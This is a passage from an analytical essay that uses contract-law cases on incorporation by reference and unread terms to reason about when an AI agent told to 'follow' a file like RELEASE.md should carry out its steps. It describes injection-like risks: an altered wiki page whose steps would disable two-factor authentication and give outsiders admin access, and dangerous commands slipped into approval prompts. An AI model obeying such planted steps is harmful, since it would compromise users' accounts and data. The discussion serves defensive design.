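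Lafferty argued that this chain was too attenuated to take away his right to go to court. Will disagreed, reasoning that a sophisticated party who signs a document has to follow up its references. She cited an earlier Delaware decision that bound a party to a term in a letter incorporated by the document it had signed. On this view, the first link requires a signature or some other clear act of assent, while each later link requires only a clear reference and a chance to read what it refers to. Delaware, unlike West Virginia, has no extra requirement when the term is an arbitration clause.

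The second link looks weaker under Pitney's rule. The notice mentioned the Fifth LLC Agreement in order to explain distributions, so a court could have adopted its payment terms and left out the arbitration clause. Will's answer was that someone who signs up to a governing agreement takes all of it, including the parts that turn out to be unwelcome. That is persuasive in Lafferty's case because he was already a member of the company, and Delaware law binds members to the operating agreement whether or not they sign it. He had also accepted 238 new units and $258,195 in distributions during 2025, which Will treated as an independent ground for the same result. A newcomer who received the same three sentences would have a better argument. (Will did not decide whether Corient could have made the change without Lafferty's consent.)

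### Preferences about style, and free shipping

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives an unusually clear example of a reference for a limited purpose. The developer adopts a shop customer's preferences only on matters of style, so the thank-you line is incorporated but the free shipping is not.

The free shipping fails for two reasons, much as Carlin's defence did. The developer limits the customer's text to style and also states that the assistant is "not authorized to provide free shipping". The limit alone would exclude the discount. So would the ban, because the customer's text has only the authority that the developer gives it. The harder case is a developer who includes neither and writes only, "Please follow these preferences." Taken literally, this would let customers set their own shipping charges. Briggs's method would help here because it reads the borrowed words according to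 what they can sensibly do in their new setting, and few shops would want a preferences box to set prices.

Style and substance can also be hard to separate. A request for one-sentence replies is about style, but a one-sentence reply might leave out that a sale item can't be returned. The assistant should keep the reply as short as it can while still including that fact, since the developer allowed the customer to change only the assistant's style.

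### Version numbers and an email to customers

Suppose the developer types, "Build a test package. Use docs/RELEASE.md for version numbers." The file contains the numbering rules and also a step that reads, "Email the customer list when the package is ready." The agent should number the package as the file directs and send no email. In a close parallel, *F. Garofalo Electric Co. v. Hartford Fire Insurance* (1992), a clause referred to an exhibit for a price, and the court refused to take quantities from the same exhibit without a similarly specific reference.

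The developer may know the email step well and still not want an email sent today, just as Guerini Stone could have known about the government's right to suspend work without agreeing to bear the cost. OpenAI's rules on autonomy lead to the same result. The October 2025 Spec lists sending emails among the side effects a model should minimise, and it requires the model to stay within the agreed scope even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. The agent can mention in its final message that the file also calls for an email.

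"For version numbers" covers more than the digits, though. If the file requires the team lead to approve any new major version, the agent should get that approval, because it is part of how the team assigns numbers. The architect's approval in the millwork case was included for the same reason. An old contracts treatise, under the heading *Sec 2045 Reference For Specific Purpose*, gives an example of a term that was left out. A city engineer had written on some building plans that the contract could not be assigned, but a reference to the plans adopted them "only as plans", so the ban did not become part of the contract. A reference therefore brings in any condition on a step the developer adopted, but not a separate task in the same file.

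Some steps will need adapting. If a developer releasing the phone app tells the agent to follow the web app's release guide, the agent should substitute the phone app's name and folder. It should be more careful with a step such as "delete the previous build from the server". On the web the new build replaces the old one, but people with older phones may still need the old build of the phone app. Changing only the name would produce a clear instruction that neither the developer nor the guide's writer had considered. Briggs avoided this mistake with "this Agreement" by checking how the substitution would affect the rest of the contract. An agent can make the same check, and should ask before it deletes anything.

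### When the file links to another page

Suppose the developer says, "Prepare the release. Follow docs/RELEASE.md," and RELEASE.md includes an instruction to write the list of changes "by following docs/CHANGES.md". The agent should follow CHANGES.md too, because both references use words that adopt a document, both name it exactly, and CHANGES.md helps with a task the developer asked for. If RELEASE.md listed CHANGES.md only as further reading, the agent could read it but would have no reason to carry out its steps.

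A purpose limit should apply to every document in a chain of references, because a file's author can't widen a reference that the developer made narrow. If the developer adopted RELEASE.md only for version numbers, a linked page about numbering can come in, but not one about publicity.

Links to outside pages need more care than *Lafferty* might suggest. All the documents in that chain came from Corient, and Lafferty had months to read them before he signed. When RELEASE.md links to an outside website, the developer chose the file, a colleague chose the link, and a stranger controls the page. The developer has also left the reading to the agent, so the agent has to make the inquiries that Will expected of Lafferty. If a step from the outside page can't easily be undone, the agent should tell the developer where the step came from before taking it.

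Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses punctuation to handle part of this problem, according to its documentation as of late October 2026. The program loads a project's CLAUDE.md file at the start of each session. If that file contains another file's path with an @ sign in front, the program imports the other file's text too. If the path is in backticks, the program treats it as a mention and doesn't import the file. This punctuation determines what gets loaded far more reliably than "subject to" determines what a contract includes. But if CLAUDE.md has an instruction in ordinary words to read AGENTS.md, Claude sees that file only if it decides to open it.

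Imported files can import further files, up to four hops. Contract law sets no such limit, and Will looked at how clear the links were, not how many. The four-hop limit controls how much text reaches the model, but it isn't evidence that the user approved of the file at the fourth hop.

Claude Code also asks the user for permission the first time a project's instruction files import something from outside the working folder, and it lists the files involved. If the user declines, those imports stay disabled. Anthropic explains that this protects users from files that other people add to a shared project. Imports in a user's personal CLAUDE.md normally need no approval, because the user wrote that file. Asking for fresh assent when a chain of imports leaves the project is practical, but a file's location is only a rough guide to who wrote it, and a colleague's file inside the project loads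 without the user being asked.

An import also brings in the whole file. A developer can't import RELEASE.md for version numbers alone. The nearest equivalent is a rule file that lists the paths it applies to. Claude Code loads it only when Claude works on matching files, so a rule for the billing code doesn't load while Claude edits the website. This limits the rule by file path, and a developer who wants to limit it by task still has to write that limit into the instructions. Even then, Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration", and says there is no guarantee that Claude will comply strictly.

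### When the purpose is broad or unstated

People often refer to a document without saying what the reference is for. "Follow docs/RELEASE.md" doesn't include a purpose, and an agent that has to infer one might choose a convenient purpose and skip the steps that don't fit that purpose.

Pitney faced the same difficulty, because Guerini Stone's subcontract gave no reason for mentioning the specifications. He inferred the reason from the sentence that mentioned them, which described the work. An agent can usually do the same with the main request. If the developer has asked it to prepare a release, the file's steps for testing, numbering and building the package plainly apply. Emailing customers to announce the release is more doubtful, because some teams would treat that as the last step of a release and others would leave it to the marketing department. The trial judge and the Supreme Court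 disagreed about the purpose of a reference even after hearing full argument, so an agent will sometimes get this wrong.

The objection is therefore partly right: the broader the reference, the less a purpose limit can do. Northrop's contract gave no hint that only some of the earlier terms applied, and Northrop had to live with the cancellation clause. Likewise, an agent told to follow every step in a file should presume that every step counts unless it conflicts with the request. (A step can fall within a broad purpose and still be one that the developer would never have expected, which calls for a different safeguard.)

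In doubtful cases the agent should compare the harm each of the two mistakes would do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects, and the October 2025 Spec tells them to minimise irreversible harm when the user's goals are unclear. If the agent leaves out the email and reports this, the developer can send it a minute later, but nobody can recall an email that has reached every customer. But leaving a step out is not always the cautious choice. Suppose the developer asks the agent to upgrade a database and to use RELEASE.md "for the commands", and a line above the commands says to make a backup first. On a strict reading that line might not count as one of the commands, but the agent should still make the backup.

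## Must the person have read the document?

The developer in the release example had read RELEASE.md before telling the agent to follow it. Many people who point an agent at a file have never opened it. The contract test requires the signer to have had "knowledge" of the incorporated terms, but courts seldom take this to mean that the signer read them. Most American courts treat people as knowing whatever they would have found by looking, provided they had a reason to look. The West Virginia court came close to requiring actual reading in Lawson's case.

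### The duty to read

New York's highest court applied this approach to a phone app in *Wu v Uber Tech., Inc.*, an opinion by Cannataro (2024). Emily Wu sued Uber in November 2020, alleging that in July an Uber driver had let her out in the middle of a Brooklyn street, where another car hit her. In January 2021 Uber emailed millions of American users about new terms of use, and the email mentioned changes to the arbitration agreement. Wu opened the email. When she next used the app, a screen headed "We've updated our terms" blocked her from continuing. It had a blue, underlined link to the terms, a checkbox beside a bold statement that she had reviewed and agreed to them, and a "Confirm" button. She checked the box and pressed the button. Uber then sought to move her lawsuit to arbitration.

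The record did not show whether Wu had followed any of the links. The court did not need to know, because it applied the objective theory of assent, which considers only outward words and conduct. Cannataro quotes a 1911 opinion in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a contract has "nothing to do with the personal, or individual, intent of the parties". A person can therefore accept terms without understanding or even seeing them.

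Someone who accepts a written contract without reading it generally bears the risk that it contains unwelcome terms, unless the other side obtained the agreement by fraud or misrepresentation. Lawyers call this the "duty to read", a slightly misleading name because nobody can sue you for failing to read a contract. The court justifies the rule on the ground that one party's carelessness or later regret would otherwise defeat the other party's reasonable expectations.

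The duty to read begins only when there is *inquiry notice*, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to look for further terms. According to Cannataro, the other side must present the terms clearly as a contract and make them available for review. The reasonable person here is neither "highly savvy" nor "a complete stranger" to smartphones. The duty also requires a realistic chance to read the terms, which Ehren Steingart did not have because he searched Mestek's website and could not find them.

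Wu had notice and had shown her assent, so her case went to an arbitrator, who would also decide whether the new terms could cover a lawsuit she had already filed. Judge Rivera dissented, arguing that even if Wu had notice of a contract, she had no notice that it would move her pending case out of court.

### Buttons, links and small print

Two other courts refused to enforce online terms because of the layout of the page. In April 2017 Nancy Wollen used HomeAdvisor, a free service that refers homeowners to contractors, to find someone to renovate her family's house in New Jersey. She clicked through six pages of questions about the project. The seventh page asked for her name and contact details and had an orange button labeled "View Matching Pros". The line "By submitting this request, you are agreeing to our Terms & Conditions" appeared under the button. The words "Terms & Conditions"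 were blue but not underlined, and linked to a seven-page document with an arbitration clause near the end. Wollen spent more than $97,000 on the renovation, was unhappy with the work, and eventually sued both the contractor and HomeAdvisor.

In *Wollen v. Gulf Stream Restoration and Cleaning, LLC*, Rose (2021) held for the New Jersey Appellate Division that Wollen had not agreed to arbitrate. The button on HomeAdvisor's page came before the line about terms, so a user might press it without reading further or expect to see the terms afterwards. Rose tied this to incorporation by reference, citing the court's earlier decision about a law firm's billing policies, and found that "knowledge and assent" were missing. Rose suggested that the page could tell users to click the link, ask them to acknowledge the terms, or make them scroll through the document before submitting a request. HomeAdvisor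 could have secured knowledge and assent in these ways without getting anyone to read the terms, since many people scroll without reading.

Katherine Chabolla saw a similar notice three times in January 2020 while buying a trial subscription to ClassPass, which sells access to gyms. The subscription cost $39 for the first month and $79 a month after that. She later sued over charges that resumed when gyms reopened during the pandemic. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, examined her purchase screen by screen in *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc.* (Mendoza, 2025).

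The first sign-up screen asked for an email address and had a "Continue" button, with a button for signing up with Facebook below it. Under both buttons, in the smallest type on the page, was a sentence stating that clicking either one meant agreeing to the Terms of Use. The second screen asked for her name and stated that "by signing up" she agreed to the terms, but its only button was again labeled "Continue". On the third screen, the payment page, "I agree to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy" appeared between a question about gift cards and a button labeled "Redeem now".

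By two votes to one, the judges held that Chabolla had not agreed. The law required reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and an action that unambiguously showed assent to them. The first screen failed on notice, because a person using email had no reason to read past the "Continue" button. The other two failed on assent, because neither explained which click would count as agreeing. ClassPass argued that the three screens were clear when taken together, but Mendoza replied that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Judge Bybee dissented because he thought three notices and three clicks were more than enough.

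Outcomes are hard to predict. Rose lists decisions about Uber's older sign-up screens, which used nearly the same sentence about creating an account. A federal appeals court in New York enforced the terms in 2017, but the highest court in Massachusetts declined to in 2021. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected another company's sign-up page less than two months after *Chabolla*, although one judge urged the court to adopt a "more sensical approach".

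ClassPass then won a similar case. Goldman (2026), in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?*, describes how a court bound a customer named Blackburn to ClassPass's terms without identifying which of three screens had formed the agreement, and suggests that nobody should expect a logical explanation. Blackburn signed up with Facebook, which may be part of the explanation. On the screen Chabolla saw, the notice was directly below the Facebook button. If the earlier screen had the same layout, Blackburn was much more likely to notice it.

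The judges in these cases disagreed about fonts, buttons and wording, but none of the three opinions made the result depend on proof that the customer had read the terms.

### How few people read

Companies benefit from not having to show that a customer read their terms, because almost nobody reads them. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

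An earlier version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), used a somewhat smaller sample and explains the method. A research company had recruited American households to install a program that recorded every web page they visited and for how long. The researchers took the data for January 2007 and counted anyone who kept a licence page open for more than one second as a reader, which is a generous test. But they left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at checkout, so their figure measures how many people go looking for terms. More people might read terms put in front of them.

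Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 participants to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. All of them saw its terms of service, which would take an average adult 15 to 17 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and 93% agreed to them. 98% missed the clauses that provided for sharing users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and for handing over a first-born child as payment. People have less reason to be careful when joining a network for a survey than when signing a lease, but the same is true of everyday transactions such as ordering a taxi.

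More prominent notices don't seem to get many more people to read the terms. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that displaying a software licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were as likely to buy the product whether or not the licence was one-sided. These findings are awkward for decisions like *Chabolla*, in which courts analyze the size and color of a link at length. Moving a notice above the button gives users a better opportunity to read, but hardly any will take it. The rules make more sense as a way of deciding who bears the risk of unread terms than as a way of getting people to read.

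Some economists think an "informed minority" protects buyers who don't read the terms. If enough careful buyers compare terms and walk away from bad ones, sellers who can't tell which buyers are careful have to offer everyone decent terms. In one well-known numerical example, the minority is a third of buyers. Bakos and colleagues estimated that with only 0.2% reading, a software seller would do better to lose every reader than to pay for a single buyer-friendly term, such as maintenance and support. They acknowledge that concern for reputation may still restrain sellers. They also found that shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or the software was free, so the few who read may be choosing sensibly what to check.

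### Approving an agent's commands

Users of coding agents are no more careful. Claude Code traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

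Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To test how people respond to a harmful one, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, who did coding work without knowing which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, though the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. In August 2026 Anthropic made that check the default on most of its non-enterprise plans, in place of asking the user each time.

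By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger, but they have at least looked at it. A single plan at the start of a task is easier to think about than the sixtieth request to run a command.

### The developer who never opened RELEASE.md

Suppose the developer is new to the team, has heard that releases follow docs/RELEASE.md, and types, "Prepare the release. Follow docs/RELEASE.md," without opening the file. This developer had much clearer notice than Wollen or Chabolla did. The developer typed the reference, rather than having to spot it under an orange button, and anyone who tells an agent to follow a document knows that the document contains instructions.

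Files that load automatically are different. If the developer downloads a stranger's project and starts an agent in it, the agent may read an AGENTS.md file that the developer has never heard of. The closest contract is a "browsewrap", which people supposedly accept merely by using a website, and Mendoza notes that courts consistently refuse to enforce those. The file may still be worth following as a good guide to how the project works. But its authority can't come from the developer's agreement, so the agent should be slower to take a risky step based on that file alone.

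For the file that the developer did name, there are three possible rules.

The strictest rule would give the file authority only over steps that the developer has read. An agent can't reliably apply this rule because it can't see what the developer has read. Asking would not help much, since people can say they have read something when they haven't, as Wu may have done when she checked a box stating that she had reviewed Uber's terms. If the agent showed the whole file and required approval, most developers would approve it without reading it. The rule would also give odd results. A developer who skimmed the steps a year ago and forgot them would satisfy it, but a newcomer who sensibly relied on the team's established procedure without reading it would not.

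At the other extreme, every instruction in the file would have authority. This rule is simple and close to how courts describe the duty to read. But courts apply that duty after the event, when a judge can still find fraud or strike out an oppressive clause. By the time anyone reviews an agent's actions, it may already have deleted files. The rule would also let anyone who can edit RELEASE.md direct the agent of any user who tells it to follow that file.

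The middle rule gives authority to what the user had a fair chance to read, and it handles most cases sensibly. A plain-English page in the team's own repository easily qualifies, because the developer could have opened it in a few seconds. So does the agreement that bound Lafferty, who had access to it for ten months. A file that the developer's account can't open does not qualify, and neither does a web page that the agent first finds halfway through the job. The developer gave the instruction before anyone knew that page would matter, much as U-Haul's customers signed before they received the addendum. The agent can still use the page as information, but it can't treat the developer's silence about the page's contents as agreement.

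Length and form should matter too. Few people could learn anything from a 3,000-line machine-generated script, even though it is as available as RELEASE.md.

### Delegating the reading

A developer who is new to the team writes "follow RELEASE.md" because they don't know how the team prepares a release, so the middle rule shouldn't be read as excusing a failure to read the file. If the agent discounted the steps the developer hadn't read, it would leave out the ones the developer was least able to supply, such as signing the package with the company's key. Similarly, a manager who tells an assistant to book travel under the finance department's rules usually hasn't read those rules, and would be annoyed to be sent a copy and asked to confirm each one.

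The agent also reads the file. HomeAdvisor could not count on its customers to do that, and consumer contracts often bind customers when nobody on their side has read the terms. The developer has handed the reading to an agent that goes through every line before acting and can report anything odd. This is a good reason to worry less about instruction files the developer hasn't read than about unread contracts, as long as the agent does report what it finds.

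Agreeing to an unseen document is almost no evidence of agreement with any particular line in it. Hundreds of people in the NameDrop study accepted terms that included giving up a child, but this doesn't show that they were willing to do so. In the same way, when a developer who has never opened RELEASE.md writes "follow RELEASE.md", the instruction is good evidence that they want the release done the team's way, but poor evidence that they want to erase the build server, even if that is step seven. The developer also can't be relied on to catch a mistake in a file they haven't read.

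The usual justification for the duty to read is also much weaker here. New York law holds careless signers to their contracts in order to protect the other party's reasonable expectations. The colleague who wrote RELEASE.md gave nothing in exchange for the developer's instruction and loses nothing if the agent pauses before step seven. The developer's failure to read the file may be a fair reason to make them pay for a loss that has already happened, but it gives the agent no reason to cause that loss.

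These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different steps. The newcomer's instruction covers what a release guide normally contains, including technical steps the newcomer couldn't have named. The more unusual a step is for a release guide, and the more damage a wrong guess would do, the weaker the instruction is as evidence that the newcomer authorized it.

### How much the user controls and knows

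When deciding whether to follow instructions in a text, the model is also supposed to consider how much the user knows about the text and controls it, according to OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec. This treats knowledge of the text as a matter of degree and adds control, which inquiry notice mostly ignores. Chabolla, for example, could have read all of ClassPass's terms but had no power to change them.

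People often have some control over a document they don't know, or know a document they can't control. The newcomer has no knowledge of RELEASE.md but has some control over it, since anyone on the team can correct the page or object to a change. A developer who finds a release checklist on a stranger's blog and reads it carefully knows what it says but has no control over it. Both references can deserve to be followed, for different reasons. RELEASE.md is safeguarded by the team's upkeep of the file. The safeguard for the blog is the developer's own reading, so the agent should be wary if the page contains anything that the developer, judging by the request, doesn't seem to have expected.

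That second safeguard resembles the informed minority, and it is probably more reliable in a small team than in the software market. If three colleagues run the steps every fortnight, they will soon notice a bad one, and they want the same thing from the file as the newcomer. A software company's few careful customers only affect its terms if losing them would cost it money, whereas a colleague can fix the page. An agent can look for signs of this in the repository's history, such as regular edits by several people or a second person's approval of each change. A file that one unknown contributor added last week and nobody has touched since offers the newcomer no such protection.

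But control can be nominal. In a company with thousands of engineers, the developer may have permission to edit a file without knowing it exists. A model must also guess both factors from a folder name and a few messages, and it will sometimes guess wrong. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating an instruction as inapplicable if the model suspects the instruction is mistaken. A model that has read RELEASE.md will often be better able to suspect a mistake than the person who told it to follow the file.

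The easiest remedy is for the agent to tell the developer what the file involves before it starts. It should not ask for approval of every step, because the developer would soon approve them without looking. It could instead give a short plan, such as "I'll run the tests, raise the version to 4.2 and build the package. RELEASE.md also says to delete the 4.0 builds, which I can't undo." Without having read the file, the developer then knows about the one step that can't be undone.

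## Terms that nobody would expect to find in the document

Someone who has fair notice of a document may still not be bound by a particular term in it. If the term is unusually harsh, English courts will enforce it only if the party relying on it fairly brought that term itself to the other side's attention.

### The red hand and the holding fee

The rule that a more unreasonable clause needs more notice began as a remark by Lord Justice Denning in *Spurling v Bradshaw* (1956). Vos (2025) quotes it in *MS Amlin Marine NV v King Trader Limited & Ors*. The owner of some barrels of orange juice had claimed against a warehouse for damage to them, and the warehouse relied on printed conditions that excluded its liability. Denning said some clauses would have to be in red ink with "a red hand pointing to" them. The remark did not affect the outcome, because he did not think this clause was so bad,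 and the warehouse won.

*Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971) involved a much worse clause. A car park's ticket referred to conditions on a pillar opposite the ticket machine. A few words in the middle of a provision about damage to property also excluded liability for injuries to customers. Denning repeated his remark about the red hand, but Lord Justice Megaw's explanation is more useful. If all the conditions are usual, it may be enough to tell the customer that there are some conditions, but if one is unusual, the customer needs notice of that one. A driver might expect a car park to disclaim liability for scratches and dents, but not to take away a statutory right to compensation for injury.

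The harsh term in *Interfoto Picture Library Ltd v Stiletto Visual Programmes Ltd* (1987) was a late fee. Stiletto, an advertising agency, needed photographs for a presentation and asked Interfoto, a picture library it had not used before. The library sent 47 transparencies in a padded bag, with conditions printed on the delivery note. Condition 2 charged £5 a day for each transparency kept longer than fourteen days. The agency put the bag aside and forgot about it, probably without ever reading the condition. The fee for all 47 transparencies was £235 a day, and the library eventually billed the agency £3,784.

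The agency lost at trial and won on appeal, though the two appeal judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice Dillon held that the condition had never become part of the contract, because the agency could not have guessed at such an "exorbitant" fee unless someone drew attention to it. Lord Justice Bingham asked whether it was fair, given the deal and the parties, to hold the agency to the condition, and concluded that it was not. He added that the agency could not have complained about terms that were common in the business. The court awarded the library a reasonable sum instead of the fee.

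### Two screens showing a million pounds

In August 2015 Joan Parker-Grennan paid £5 to play an online National Lottery game run by Camelot, in which players win by matching numbers. Two 15s flashed on her screen, with a message that she had won £10. She also noticed two 1s, which were not flashing, with a prize of £1 million. She took a screenshot and claimed the £1 million. Camelot's computer had fixed her prize at £10 when she pressed "Play", but a coding error had produced the extra match.

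In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot*, Andrews (2024) held that Parker-Grennan had won £10, because under the game's procedures a winning pair would flash and each play could win only one prize. That decided the case, but Andrews also considered how online terms become part of a contract, because the Court of Appeal had never done so. Parker-Grennan had clicked to accept the latest terms, which were in plain English and easy to open. Camelot did not need to highlight the terms it relied on, since people expect a game to have rules and a limit of one prize per play is common. The trial judge had doubts about only one clause, which let Camelot cancel a play if the screen did not match the computer's result. Andrews agreed that Camelot might have trouble relying on that clause if the screen had announced a £1 million win with flashing lights and then confirmed it.

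Something similar had already happened to Corrine Durber. In October 2020 she was playing Wild Hatter on the Paddy Power website and got to spin a jackpot wheel. The wheel stopped at the "Monster Jackpot" of £1,097,132.71. PPB, the company behind the site, paid her £20,265.14, the smaller "Daily Jackpot" that its random number generator had chosen. Someone had swapped the two jackpots in the software that drew the wheel, and the mistake lasted 48 days. PPB relied on one clause that made its server records override the screen, and another that excluded liability for "systems or communications" errors and let it cancel the play.

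Ritchie (2025), in *Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited*, gave judgment for Durber, mainly because of what the contract meant. The game's rules told players to spin the wheel "to determine" which jackpot they would win, the contract gave those rules priority, and the clause about errors did not cover a human mistake. He also held, in case he was wrong about the meaning, that both clauses were unusual and onerous and that PPB had not done enough to point them out. They were in the middle of 45 pages of small print and missing from the index, and PPB could not show that it had told her about the latest version. PPB's clause made the customer bear the loss from PPB's own mistakes, however careless, whereas the picture library's fee resulted from the customer's delay.

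Both companies let a computer decide who had won, and Ritchie saw nothing unusual in that by itself. It became unusual in PPB's contract because the rules of the game had told the player something else. A term can therefore be surprising because of what the rest of the document leads people to expect, even if many companies use similar terms. (In both cases the discussion of notice was a second line of reasoning, so neither decision depends on it.)

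### Harsh terms that everyone uses

Vos, who leads the civil courts in England and Wales, restated the rule in November 2025 and stressed how rarely it applies. A ship had run aground in the Solomon Islands, and its owner won more than $47 million, including costs and interest, against the company that had hired the ship. That company was insolvent and couldn't pay. Its insurer refused to pay because the policy covered only liabilities that the company had already paid itself.

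The court enforced the clause even though it defeats an insurance policy just when the policy matters most. Under Vos's version of the rule, a "particularly onerous or unusual" standard term does not bind someone who does not actually know of it, unless the party relying on it brought it fairly and reasonably to that person's attention. Vos thought this clause was neither unusual nor harsh enough to meet that high threshold. Such clauses are common in marine insurance, and the company had a professional broker. He declined to add a formal sliding scale under which worse clauses need more notice, preferring to let the facts of each case decide whether a term is onerous or unusual and whether the notice was sufficient.

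Judges disagree about how much weight to give to a term being common. Lewis Silkin's *Onerous term not incorporated into a contract and was a penalty anyway* (2021) describes a dispute about an administration charge in a supplier's online terms. The judge thought the terms as a whole had only just become part of the contract, but that the charge had not, because the supplier had "positively concealed" it. The judge gave little weight to other dealers' use of similar clauses. Vos replied that a common clause is less likely to count as onerous, especially between businesses.

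That dispute matters for incorporation by reference because the customer had signed an order form. In England, a signature normally binds people to everything in the document they sign, even if they haven't read it (EM Law, 2021). The same had seemed true of a separate document that the form mentioned. SampsonLegal's *Unusual or Onerous Terms* reports that the judge rejected this, and the supplier's claim for £180,000 failed. A harsh term is therefore easier to challenge in an incorporated document than in the signed document itself.

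An American rule depends less on how the drafter presented a term than on what the drafter had reason to believe. Under section 211(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a term in a standard form is not part of the agreement if the drafter had reason to think the other party would have refused the form on learning that it contained the term. The official commentary lets courts infer that the drafter had such reason when a term is bizarre or oppressive, or defeats the main purpose of the deal. Ritchie made a similar point when he wrote that taking away a gambler's winnings "undermines the whole purpose of the activity". Arizona's courts have used the section, mostly against insurers, but many states have not adopted it.

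Other American rules do concern presentation. In Texas, a clause that relieves a party of responsibility for its own negligence must be conspicuous, which usually means a heading, capitals or contrasting type that a reasonable reader would notice. *Matador v. Weatherford*, a dispute between an oil producer and an oilfield-services company, discusses the requirement in connection with limits on liability. The requirement applies because of what such limits can cost a party, not because they are rare, since they are ordinary in the oil business.

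### The wiki page and the four responses

In OpenAI's example of the altered wiki page, two of the security steps would turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. Only one of the four responses in the October 2025 Model Spec works here (the four are to ignore, follow, ask, or make a best guess and say so).

The assistant should ask the user about the two steps. A court would disregard an onerous clause, but OpenAI reserves that response for instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, and a security page might be about two-factor authentication. If the assistant skipped the steps without comment, the user would also not learn that someone may have broken into the wiki. The assistant can't simply follow the steps either, because they are neither clearly intended nor low-risk. If it followed them and reported its assumption afterwards, the warning would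 come as late as U-Haul's addendum, and outsiders might already control the accounts.

In OpenAI's example reply, the assistant explains that it is asking because the steps contradict normal security practice and an IT department would not usually want them. It then asks for confirmation before making any changes, including the ordinary ones. That is sensible when someone may have altered the page since the user last checked it, because the attacker could have written the ordinary-looking steps too.

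By asking, the agent draws attention to the harsh term before it takes effect, which the picture library failed to do. The agent can also adapt the test in section 211(3) and consider whether there is reason to think that this person would not have said "follow the page" if they had known about this step.

### Surprise and harm

OpenAI tells its models to minimise "bad surprises", which it defines as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user might not have meant to allow. This definition combines how surprising a step is in that kind of document with how much harm it could do. The two do not always coincide. The insurer's clause, for example, was unsurprising but ruinous. The table gives an example of each combination for RELEASE.md.

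| Step in RELEASE.md | Surprising in a release guide? | Possible harm | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an entry to the list of changes | No | Small | Do it |
| Name the release after a cheese | Yes | Small | Do it and mention it |
| Convert the team's shared database to the new format | No | Serious | Take precautions, then do it |
| Delete old backups | Yes | Serious | Ask first |

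The cheese is harmless, and asking about it would waste the developer's time. But an agent can misjudge what is harmless. NetworkManager's instruction to include the word "biblioklept" is easy to obey, yet it exposes a contributor who has not read the patch. An agent can guard against this kind of mistake with little effort by mentioning odd steps in its final message.

The database conversion does not fit OpenAI's four responses well. It is too dangerous for "follow" and too clearly intended for "ask", so a model that read the list literally would proceed and tell the user. OpenAI is more careful elsewhere. When a user explicitly asks for help deleting old promotional emails, the recommended reply offers to archive them instead. OpenAI also recommends a backup and a trial run for steps that can't be undone. An agent that has tried the conversion on a copy and saved the original has removed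 most of the danger and can usually continue without asking.

### A step that deletes old backups

Suppose the ninth step in RELEASE.md is "Delete old backups." Release guides often include a step that deletes old builds to save space, but a team needs its backups most when a new release goes wrong. The step also does not define "old." An agent that took it to mean anything made before today could erase the only good copy of the team's data.

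The agent should finish the steps that do not depend on this one, list the backups it thinks the step covers, and ask. If there isn't enough disk space to build the package, it will have to ask sooner. It could also offer to move the backups elsewhere, as in OpenAI's example with the emails. Unlike the altered wiki page, RELEASE.md shows no sign of tampering, so one worrying step is not a reason to stop running the tests.

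More information could make the step unsurprising. RELEASE.md might explain that the team keeps the last ten backups, and the repository might contain a script that has deleted the eleventh at every release for two years. The step would then be more like Camelot's limit of one prize per play. Or the developer might have typed, "Follow docs/RELEASE.md, including the backup clean-up." The English rule protects only people who do not know of the term, and this developer does. The agent should still check which backups the step covers, but it has no reason to doubt that the developer wants the clean-up.

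The ninth step would be more suspicious if RELEASE.md opened with a promise that nothing in it affects stored data. The step would then contradict the guide, much as PPB's clause contradicted the rules of its game. It would also be more suspicious in a hidden comment, which a web browser leaves out when it displays the page but an agent sees when it opens the file. Teams have innocent reasons for such comments. But a developer who carefully read the displayed page could not have noticed the step, so the agent should not treat "follow RELEASE.md" as approval of it.

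### How an agent can know what is unusual

"Unusual" is a vague word, and an agent that has just opened a project may not know what its team normally does. Courts have the same difficulty. Andrews quotes an earlier judge as saying that the words "onerous or unusual" are "not terms of art", and judges often have little evidence of what is normal. PPB had long experience in online gambling but gave Ritchie no evidence that its clause about errors was usual in the industry. Vos refused to admit the insurer's late evidence about other companies' policies.

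Ritchie counted the missing evidence against PPB, the party relying on the clause. An agent can treat dangerous steps similarly. If it finds no sign that a team routinely deletes its backups, it should assume that the team does not. The repository's history, scripts and earlier release notes will often show what happened last time. This is better evidence than either judge had, and it takes seconds to check.

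Vagueness also matters less if the agent considers harm separately. If the agent can't tell whether a harmless step is normal, it can do the step and mention it. If the step could destroy something, the agent can ask the developer one question first. The objection is strongest for a team with many unusual habits, whose members would get the same questions at every release and soon approve them without reading. They need a way to answer once, such as a permission in the agent's settings or a line in the developer's own standing instructions.

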